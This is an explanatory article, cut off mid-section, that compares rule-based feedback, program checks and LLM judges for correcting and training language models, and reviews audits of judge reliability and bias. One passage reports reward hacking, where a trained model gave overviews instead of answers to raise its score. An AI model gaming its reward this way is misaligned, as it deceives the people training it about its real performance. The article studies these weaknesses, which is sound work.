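# Rule-based feedback and LLM judges: which corrects model outputs more reliably?

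## What is the difference between rule-based feedback and an LLM judge?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce text that needs correcting, and developers commonly automate the correction in two ways. Rule-based feedback names an explicit rule that the text broke. An explicit rule is a written requirement, such as "no hashtags", that one can check on its own. An LLM judge is an LLM that a developer asks to evaluate the text. The two overlap because a judge can work through a list of rules, and researchers often use the same terms for different setups.

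### One response, four reports

Suppose a library asks a model for a social media post about its book sale. The request sets three rules: at most 50 words, no hashtags, mention the date. The model produces this:

> Our spring book sale opens on Saturday 14 March at 10 a.m. Paperbacks cost one pound, hardbacks two. Bring a bag and come early for the best shelves. #BookSale

The post is 29 words long and gives the date, but it ends with a hashtag. The following four reports on it are invented examples, each in a common form.

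| Checker | Report |
|---|---|
| Overall judge, scoring | 8 out of 10. The post is clear and friendly. |
| Overall judge, comparing | Post A is better than post B. |
| Rule-guided judge | Word limit: met. Hashtags: broken, because the post ends with "#BookSale". Date: met. |
| Program check | Words: 29, pass. Hashtags: found "#BookSale", fail. Date: found "14 March", pass. |

An overall judge gives one verdict on general quality. Suppose it compares the first post with post B, "The library's book sale is on 14 March." Post B obeys all three rules but is dull. The judge sees the whole request, including the hashtag ban, but is asked to pick the better post, so it may well choose a lively one with a stray hashtag. A rule-guided judge answers the narrower question of whether a post meets each rule, and explains why or why not. A program check is ordinary code, such as a search for a "#" followed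 by a letter, and always returns the same answer for the same post.

### Three separate choices

The library wrote down three requirements for a good post, while a judge asked for a mark out of ten relies on its training for the criteria it isn't given. People can dispute and amend a written standard, but it also leaves things out. A post consisting only of the words "14 March" obeys all three of the library's rules. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with training a model on yes/no questions drawn from each user's instruction. In early experiments, the model sometimes gave a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. This looked like reward hacking, in which a trained model raises its measured reward without getting better at the intended task. The researchers responded by adding a requirement to every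 checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

The developer also chooses whether a program or a model does the checking. A program can check only rules that someone has made explicit. The developer can ask a model to check any rule that fits in a sentence, including "friendly in tone", which no short program can test. Some systems use both. In the checklist method, a judge scores each item from 0 to 100. If a program can test the item exactly, the method averages the judge's score with the program's result, which is either 0 or 100.

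Feedback also varies in form. It can be a score, a choice between two texts or a named fault, and written rules don't always produce named faults. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, which are lists of explicit rules, often weighted, for grading one output or one kind of output. In one version, a judge model ruled on each item separately and a formula combined the results. In another, the same judge model received the whole rubric but returned only a single rating from 1 to 10. Conversely, a judge that gives an overall mark without a rubric will often explain that mark, and the explanation may name a fault that no rule mentions.

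### Two meanings of "rule-based"

In some papers, "rule-based" means that a program does the checking. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, distinguishes a "rule-based" reward from a "model-based" one. The rule-based reward covers maths problems whose final answer must appear in a set format, such as inside a box, and coding problems that come with test cases. DeepSeek calls this approach "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Its next model report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags and weights it equally with the reward for a correct answer. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) credits DeepSeek-R1 with making such rewards prominent.

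OpenAI uses a similar term, "rule based rewards", for a method in which a language model applies explicit rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) sets out rules for how a chatbot should refuse a dangerous request, for instance that a refusal should contain a short apology and should not be judgmental. A language model then estimates how likely a given reply is to meet each condition. *VTool-R1* (2025) falls somewhere in between. It uses an LLM judge to decide whether a model's reading of a chart matches the known answer, and calls the result a "pseudo rule-based reward".

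Studies of one kind of feedback do not settle questions about the other. Mu and colleagues tuned their LLM grader on 518 replies they had labelled by hand. Its average accuracy on those replies ranged from 44 percent with their smallest model, which is worse than random guessing on a yes/no question, to 94 percent with their largest. The accuracy of a program that looks for hashtags does not depend on model size, but such a program can miss cases its programmer did not anticipate. The library's date rule, for example, should accept both "14/3" and "the fourteenth of March". DeepSeek's success with boxed maths answers therefore does not show that a model can recognise a judgmental refusal, nor do a grader's mistakes about tone count against running test cases on code.

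### Revising an answer and training a model

Developers use feedback to fix the current answer or to change the model that wrote it. To fix an answer, they use a repair loop, in which software checks the output, sends a report back to the model and asks for a revision, perhaps several times. The wording of the report matters because the model receives it as text. For example, "The post ends with '#BookSale'" identifies text the model can delete, while "8 out of 10" doesn't identify anything to change.

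Training aims at every later answer. In reinforcement learning, the usual method here, the model produces several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more likely. A list of broken rules has to become a number first. Gunjal and colleagues do this, when the judge rules on each item separately, with a weighted average:

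reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the output meets that rule and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the rule's weight. They gave "essential" rules a weight of 1.0 and "important" ones 0.7. If the date is essential and the other two rules are important, the library post scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.4, or about 0.71. Without the hashtag, it would score 1.

Gunjal et al. and DeepSeek both then use GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt. It takes each reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two posts at 0.71 and two at 1, the posts with hashtags come out at −1 and the posts without at +1, so training makes the model more likely to write posts without hashtags. If an overall judge gave all four posts an 8, training on those scores would favour neither kind. Other methods use the scores only to pick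 the better of two answers, and train on the pair.

In the repair loop, the model receives a sentence about a hashtag, while in this kind of training it receives only a low score, 0.71, without the reason. It can learn that low scores go with hashtags only by training on many posts. Even if a stated reason helps a model revise, the same reason may not help in training, where the model may never receive it.

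### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is when it reports a good output as faulty or a satisfied rule as broken. A miss is when it passes a faulty output as good or a broken rule as satisfied. Most papers use the terms false positive and false negative, but which error each term refers to depends on what the researchers set out to detect.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words. One instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks around it make a plain text search fail, and the program reports a broken rule, which is a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues call this a false negative because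 their program looks for compliance, though it would be a false positive for a program that looked for faults. They also ran a looser check, which removes the asterisks and tries the text again without its first or last line. This check passes the cake email, but it can also pass an answer that breaks its word limit, which is a miss. Under the looser check, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 followed every instruction rose from 76.9 to 79.3 percent.

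Counting agreements has a trap of its own. Suppose a careful person has gone through 100 posts and found that 20 of them break some rule, and a judge then goes through the same posts. (The numbers are made up.)

| | Judge reports a fault | Judge reports no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 12 | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Rule met | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the person on 84 posts out of 100. That sounds respectable, but a judge that passed every post without looking would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general form:

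κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person and the judge each flag 20 percent of the posts. Two raters flagging posts at random at that rate would both flag a post 4 percent of the time and both pass it 64 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, which means its agreement is no better than chance.

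Kappa does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly misses or false alarms, so the counts are still needed. This judge missed 40 percent of the broken rules and raised a false alarm on only 10 percent of the good posts. In a repair loop, it would prompt few needless edits but leave many faults uncorrected.

### History, 2022 to 2026

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written principles to correct a model's answers in *Constitutional AI*. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They asked the model to criticise its own answer under one of 16 written principles and then rewrite it, and they repeated the cycle with principles drawn at random. After training a model on the rewritten answers, they had a model choose the less harmful of two answers, again under a written principle, and used those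 choices to set the reward for further training. They also tried asking for the rewrite without the criticism. The criticism helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewrites were still generally less harmful than the originals. The request to rewrite still described what to remove, so this comparison took away only the named fault and kept the written standard. This is early evidence that naming the fault may matter less than one would think, though the scores came from another model, trained on human preferences.

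LLM judges became popular in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to grade chatbots on open-ended questions, and they considered it extremely hard to devise a rule-based program for this. They wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-Bench), collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared the votes with GPT-4's. On answers to the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, with a coin toss as the baseline, the figures are 0.70 and 0.62. These figures exclude ties, including pairs on which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With ties included, agreement falls to 66 and 63 percent. The researchers also found that judges tended to favour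 whichever answer came first and could be misled by padding, and people have continued to measure these weaknesses in newer models. The findings did not slow adoption much, and within the month LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) had added GPT-4's MT-Bench grades to a public ranking of chatbots.

The return to explicit rules began with concern about how much discretion raters and models had. At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues noticed that some of the people ranking replies about self-harm preferred the ones with a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. They also objected that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves a model to decide what harm is. Their rule-based rewards split the policy into small yes/no statements. In 2025 other groups extended the idea beyond safety, with a separate list of rules for each prompt. *From Holistic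 Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Most training projects could not afford that and had a language model write the rules, as the checklist method did for 130,000 instructions. By 2026 this work had its own surveys, and new training methods such as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) were still appearing in November. Meanwhile, "rubric" has become as loose a term as "rule-based". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adopts a definition that allows an LLM judge, a verifier or a trained reward model to score the criteria, so calling a method rubric-based doesn't specify how its criteria are checked.

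### The claim to test

Much of the enthusiasm for rules comes from the claim that naming the broken rules, with reasons, gives a more reliable correction signal than an overall verdict. Chen and colleagues argue that an overall verdict combines many separate judgments into one signal that is too coarse to guide a specific repair. Mu and colleagues give a different reason. They observed in their own work that models are more accurate when they answer a small question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate a whole reply against a long policy. This is plausible, but it concerns only the checking. A checker could get every rule right and still be a poor guide if the rules leave out what the reader cared about.

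A fair test would also change only one thing at a time. If a program that names the hashtag leads to better revisions than a model's "8 out of 10", the cause could be the written rule, the program or the named fault. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* comes closer to such a test than most papers. One of its baselines drops the checklist but keeps the same judge model, uses a nearly identical prompt and averages the same number of sampled scores, 25. But programs also help score some of the checklist items, so the baseline lacks both the checklist and the programs.

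## How reliable are LLM judges when asked for an overall verdict?

Suppose the library asks an overall judge to choose between the lively post with the hashtag and the dull one without it. The library could test how far to trust the choice by repeating the question, swapping the order of the posts, rewording the request, padding one post with a harmless phrase or giving the job to another model. None of these changes should affect the verdict, so a robust judge gives the same one every time. People can also write text specifically to fool a judge, which is a separate problem.

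The library could also test the judge's validity, meaning whether its verdicts are right, by asking readers which post they prefer and checking whether the judge agrees. Repeating the question tests only repeatability, and a judge that always picked the first post would pass that test even though its verdicts would be useless.

### Agreement with people

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. Each model judged which of two answers to the same question was better. They collected about 541,000 judgments and describe the audit as the largest of its kind to date. The oldest models, such as Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o, date from 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

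The benchmarks differ in how they define a correct verdict. MT-Bench, the set of chatbot questions from 2023, has 2,391 comparisons with human votes. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, many of them in maths and coding, and the correct verdict is the one that picks the objectively correct answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one answer marked as better.

| Benchmark | The right verdict is | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
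|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | the answer people preferred | 79 to 85% | 0.376 to 0.511 |
| JudgeBench | the correct answer | 65 to 96% | 0.271 to 0.875 |
| RewardBench | the answer marked as better | 83 to 96% | 0.616 to 0.898 |

The judges score similarly on MT-Bench but very differently on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, apparently because one passage puts Llama 19th, but the kappa values put it 20th.) Ranks on MT-Bench don't mean much, since neighbouring judges there are less than 0.01 of kappa apart on average. But Llama's kappa also fell, from 0.465 on MT-Bench to 0.283 on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.489 to 0.875. A developer comparing the two on MT-Bench alone would have seen little difference between them.

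Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the top four on all three benchmarks. For the other models, how well they predicted which answer people like was a poor indicator of how well they identified the correct one.

### How 85 percent agreement became a kappa of 0.5

In their audit, Norman and colleagues find that every judge's raw agreement with people on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, a gap they call "kappa deflation". They attribute this to chance agreement, and conclude that a judge with 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

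Chance cannot explain a gap that large. If two labels are equally common, two raters agree by chance half the time, so 85 percent agreement, which GPT-4 reached in 2023, gives a kappa of 0.70.

The paper assumes three equally common labels (A, B and tie), which makes chance agreement rarer, about one time in three. The same 85 percent agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71 percent, and therefore very lopsided labels, but the paper describes MT-Bench's labels as balanced. It also argues that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it.

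Ties are the more likely explanation. Norman and colleagues exclude from raw agreement every comparison that people called a tie. Their kappa appears to include those comparisons, since the appendix lists the MT-Bench labels as A, B or tie. If so, the two figures cover different sets of comparisons, and the difference between them doesn't measure chance agreement.

The numbers fit this reading. If the three labels were equally common, the best judge's kappa of 0.511 would correspond to agreement on about 67 percent of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues found 66 percent agreement for GPT-4 in 2023 when they counted ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap between percent agreement and kappa shrinks to about 10 points on average, close to what chance correction alone produces. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3 percent of RewardBench's labels, which should give a kappa of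 about 0.89, and the paper reports 0.88.

The 85 percent and the kappa of 0.5 can both be right, because a good judge usually shares people's clear preferences but is much worse at recognising when people see no difference. People aren't very good at that either. The human experts in the 2023 study agreed with each other on 63 percent of comparisons with ties included, which is a kappa of about 0.44 on the same assumption. A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence against the judges, because it is about as high as the kappa between human experts.

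### Repeatable verdicts that depend on order

Norman and colleagues gave 17 of the judges the same pairs of answers three to five times, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, set to zero. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can compare more than two sets of verdicts. An alpha of 1 means that every run gave the same verdicts, and the average on MT-Bench was 0.944. They also swapped the order of the two answers and counted how often the judge changed its choice.

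| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Changed by swap, MT-Bench | Changed by swap, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.325 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.606 |

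Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable judge, yet on JudgeBench it changed more than a third of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox". These results are compatible because the order of the answers is part of what the model reads. A judge can give the same verdict every time it reads the same text and still be swayed by the order of the answers.

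They also measure position bias separately. Each pair appears in both orders, so a fair judge should pick the first slot half the time, and the measure is how far the judge's actual rate is from one half. It ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which at face value means that Qwen picked one slot about 69 percent of the time.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the swap counts. A judge that prefers the same answer in both orders picks each position once, so only changed verdicts can make it favor one position overall. If the judge always names a winner, the measure can be at most half the share of changed verdicts, or about 0.095 for Qwen on MT-Bench. The calculation may have included ties. The swap counts are safer evidence, and they support the same conclusion about Qwen.

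Position bias has weakened since the early studies. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges changed 25 to 50 percent of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. In their own tests, judges changed an average of 10 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench, where the two strongest judges changed about 2 percent. Progress has been uneven. Gemini 2.5 Flash has far more position bias than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is cheaper, which gives developers grading thousands of outputs a strong reason to use it.

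The audit may overstate or understate how reliable LLM judges are, because Norman and colleagues used a single prompt for all the comparisons and switched off or cut short the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models do before answering. Judges that reason at length may do better.

### When nothing changes except the run

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied random variation more closely, using only two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 tasks, ranging from coding to ethics, Yagubyan selected two good answers of similar quality. Each judge compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times, at the default temperature of 1.

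On average, 86 percent of a judge's verdicts on a question matched its most common verdict on that question. The rest were ties or the opposite verdict. On about half the questions, only 2.9 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common one, compared with 23.6 percent on the others. GPT-4.1-mini was least consistent on a reasoning question, where its most common verdict came up only 44 percent of the time.

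The 86 percent is how often a run agrees with the judge's usual verdict. Two runs agree with each other less often. If 14 percent of verdicts on a question go against the majority, two fresh runs disagree about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86, ignoring ties). The figure is better read as a stress test than as a typical rate, because Yagubyan picked close pairs on purpose and both judges are small models, since surpassed by several newer generations.

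Repeated scores for the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the ten-point scale, so a single score has a margin of roughly 1.2 points either way. The "8 out of 10" that the library's post received could easily have been a 7 or a 9 on another run. Noise within questions made up 45 percent of the total variation in scores.

Yagubyan argues that asking judges to choose between two answers exaggerates differences that barely exist, because the judges kept picking winners even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points. He may be right, but a side-by-side comparison might also pick up a small real difference that the scores don't show, since the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 and had little room to differ at the top of the scale. Without human verdicts on the same answers, one can't tell which explanation is right.

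Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suspects that the rest come from how the provider's servers batch and round their calculations, which users can't control.

### A different prompt or a different judge

A judge's verdict can change with the prompt as well as at random. Yagubyan wrote a second version of the judging prompt and tried both versions on ten questions, 20 times each. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. He calls the two prompts semantically equivalent, but the second also asked the judge to work in steps. With 20 runs on close pairs, a few of those changes could also be due to chance.

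Changing the judge mattered about as much. GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict matched GPT-4.1-mini's on 22 of the 29 questions (76 percent, kappa 0.51). In three of the seven disagreements, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner. Both models come from the same company, so judges from different companies might well differ more.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked what happens when a developer upgrades the judge. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, from M2 to M2.7. Two further models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as reference points. The judges worked through four datasets:

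- LLMBar, 419 pairs built to trick a judge
- PandaLM, 894 pairs covering a broad range of instructions
- 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with votes from ordinary users
- 200 answers to technical questions, each with a human grade on a three-level scale

Of 18 single-step upgrades to a newer or larger judge, only two brought an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Both were the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46 to 62 percent. On PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest one (77 against 78 percent). The best judge varied by dataset, with GLM-5.1 leading on LLMBar and the technical answers, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on the Arena sample.

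The room for improvement also depends on the dataset. On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the human labels, while people reached 0.92 with one another. On the technical answers, the best judge had a kappa of 0.62, while people reached only 0.56 with one another. Yang and colleagues reasonably call that level of human agreement a noisy ceiling. When people agree so little, a judge can match their level of agreement and still leave the developer unsure which answers are good.

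A change in an average score can come from the judge alone. If a developer replaces both the judge and the model that writes the library's posts in the same week, the scores before and after don't show whether the posts improved.

### Why more votes rarely fix a bad verdict

A common way to make an LLM judge more reliable is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. This reduces random variation, because stray verdicts tend to cancel out. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run majority 87 percent of the time. The majority of three runs matched it about 90 percent of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95 percent of the time. On the less stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90 percent.

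The target in that calculation is the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge tends to pick whichever answer comes first, it will do so in most of the 11 runs, and the majority vote will repeat the mistake while making it look more reliable. Voting also won't remove errors that come from the prompt or the model, since every run shares them. A developer can check for order bias by showing the answers in both orders, for prompt errors by trying several prompts, and for model errors by adding judges from other model families.

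A small calculation shows how much depends on shared errors. Suppose a judge is right 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, so that every vote on every question has the same 80 percent chance. The majority of three votes is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now suppose the judge is always right on 80 percent of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Its accuracy stays at 80 percent no matter how many votes it casts on each question.

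Yang and colleagues asked each judge the same question several times, at a temperature of 0.7, and estimated the correlation ρ between its errors. A ρ of 0 means that the votes are independent, and 1 means that all the votes on a question are right or wrong together. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

To predict a jury's accuracy, they assume that the judge's chance of being right, q, varies from question to question. It follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judge's average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. A high ρ makes s small and pushes q towards 0 or 1 on most questions, so the judge tends to give the same answer each time, whether right or wrong. For the judge in the example, a ρ of 0.7 would give a three-vote majority an accuracy of 80.5 percent, hardly better than one vote.

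The model's predictions were close to the actual results, with a median error on LLMBar of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a prediction that assumed independent votes. Qwen3-1.7B judged 46.3 percent of the pairs correctly with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so adding a judge from a second model family does not guarantee an independent judgment.

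Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. Accuracy on LLMBar sometimes rose sharply, for example by 32 percentage points when Qwen3-1.7B debated with GLM-5.1. Some of this apparent gain may not come from the exchange of arguments. When the software could not read a judge's reply in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A, and later rounds may have replaced these default votes. Nobody logged how often this happened. Pairs of equally strong judges gained only 0.5 to 5 points.

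### Length and self-preference

Early studies found that LLM judges favoured longer answers. Norman and colleagues report that this bias has nearly disappeared. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship. They warn against generalising from one prompt and one way of measuring.

That caution is justified because fuller answers are often better, so even a fair judge's scores should correlate somewhat with length. Values this close to zero are therefore a little surprising. Correlation also can't show how a judge's score would change if someone made a particular answer longer without improving it.

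Yang and colleagues added fixed, harmless padding to answers in LLMBar. They measured a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. The two studies used different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Together they suggest that length has become a smaller problem with stronger judges on ordinary answers, but padding can still sway a verdict, especially with a small judge on pairs designed to be tricky.

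Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, or that of closely related models. It matters for correction because developers often use the same model to write an answer and grade it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, cited by Norman and colleagues, reported in 2024 that LLM judges recognise and favour their own output. None of the three 2026 audits isolates this effect, so they don't show whether it has weakened as length bias has.

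Yagubyan's results make it hard to tell position bias from self-preference. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which he reports as a bias towards the answer shown first. But he also writes that he shuffled the order between runs, so answer A may not always have been shown first. Every answer A came from GPT-4o-mini itself, and he acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result. GPT-4.1-mini chose answer A on 17 questions, which is within the range of chance. Separating the two biases would require judges from several model families to grade one another's answers in both orders, with human verdicts on the same answers to show which were better.

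### Judging expert work

Most of these tests use chatbot answers or problems with a known solution. An LLM judge's overall verdict might be more useful where no program can check the work and qualified people are scarce. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested such a case by asking models to choose between proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of others only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement was about substance, such as how well a technique would generalise, but in 17 percent of cases one of the researchers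 had misread the proposal.

For their answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the key 77 percent of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate often compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

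The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answer key 60 percent of the time. The others, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, all scored within the range expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking means little and even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. The gap between the models and the researchers is easier to trust than the ranking.

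The models received the same scoring guide as the researchers but gave only a single preference for each pair. Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer. It scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting and 60 percent at its highest. The other models in that comparison did not improve steadily with longer reasoning. Swapping the order of the proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities shifted most tended to score worst.

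One error looks more systematic than random. The guide told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the research question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60 percent implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would get half. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. The sample is small, but the result fits the reasons the models gave for their verdicts on these pairs, which often concerned the question.

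Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance here.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for each group of five questions, each with three proposals. The answer key also records only what ten people preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

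A poor score here also doesn't mean that models lack research judgment in general, since Baig and colleagues describe choosing between proposals as one aspect of it. Unlike someone who runs experiments, a judge reading two proposals has no results that could correct a bad idea.

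## Does giving a judge explicit rules make its verdicts more reliable?

Replacing an overall judge with a rule-guided one gives the judge a written standard and also splits one large question into several small ones. Some studies change only the standard and others only the questions, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict.

### The case for and against splitting a verdict

Explicit rules might make a judge's verdicts more reliable because deciding whether a post contains a hashtag is easier than weighing everything that makes a post good. People can also check a ruling on a single rule more easily than an overall score.

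On the other hand, every extra rule is another chance to be wrong. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, work through the case where an output has to satisfy every rule to pass. Suppose each of ten rules raises a false alarm on 5 percent of good outputs, and the false alarms are independent. The share of good outputs that pass is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but together they fail four in ten good outputs. A weighted average is more forgiving because one wrong ruling only shifts the score, but someone has to choose the weights. If the library weights the date and the hashtag ban equally, a post without a date scores the same as a post with a stray hashtag, even though only the missing date leaves readers not knowing when to come. A weighted average also can't give credit for qualities that the rubric doesn't list.

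### Essays and instructions

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, report one of the clearer gains. They built a tool that gives people feedback on their writing, and to check its scores they had two English tutors mark 96 short argumentative essays for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A judge that scored with the rubric reached 0.88 agreement with the tutors' total scores, compared with 0.76 for a judge that gave an overall score without it.

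The tutors used the same rubric, however, so part of the gap may show only that a judge does better when it knows the standard people are applying. That is useful to a teacher who already has a rubric, but it doesn't show that the rubric describes good writing better than a tutor's overall impression would. Agreement was lower on the separate criteria than on the total, ranging from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use. On 640 other essays that different experts had marked, agreement on the rubric-based total was 0.68.

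Explicit rules seem well suited to judging instruction following, since the instruction already contains them. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used 50 instructions with five answers each. Three experts had scored every answer overall from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about its separate requirements. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order the same items. A tau of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

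| What GPT-4o gave | What the experts gave | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | One overall score | 0.536 |
| Yes/no answers, one question per call | Yes/no answers | 0.464 |
| Yes/no answers, all questions in one call | Yes/no answers | 0.167 |

The overall score is higher, but this is weak evidence against rules because the first row uses a different human standard and a different scale from the other two. The drop from 0.464 to 0.167 is a fairer comparison because only the way of asking changed. When GPT-4o was given all the questions together, it leaned heavily towards "yes". Llama 3.1 70B showed almost the same drop. Both models date from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

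Scoring answers by the share of requirements they meet would not fully reproduce experts' overall ranking, even if the judge agreed with the experts on every requirement. Huynh and colleagues ranked answers by the share of requirements each one met, according to the experts, and compared this with the ranking from the same experts' overall scores. Tau was only between 0.53 and 0.55, so the two rankings were rather different. One likely reason is that the share counts every requirement equally, so an answer that misses a small formatting request loses as much as one that misses the main task.

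### Too lenient without rules, too strict with the wrong ones

Asgari and colleagues built a test in which they knew every fault in advance. They made 12 imaginary cloud computing systems, each with two planted security weaknesses, and wrote correct and flawed reports on them. Three Claude models then judged the reports.

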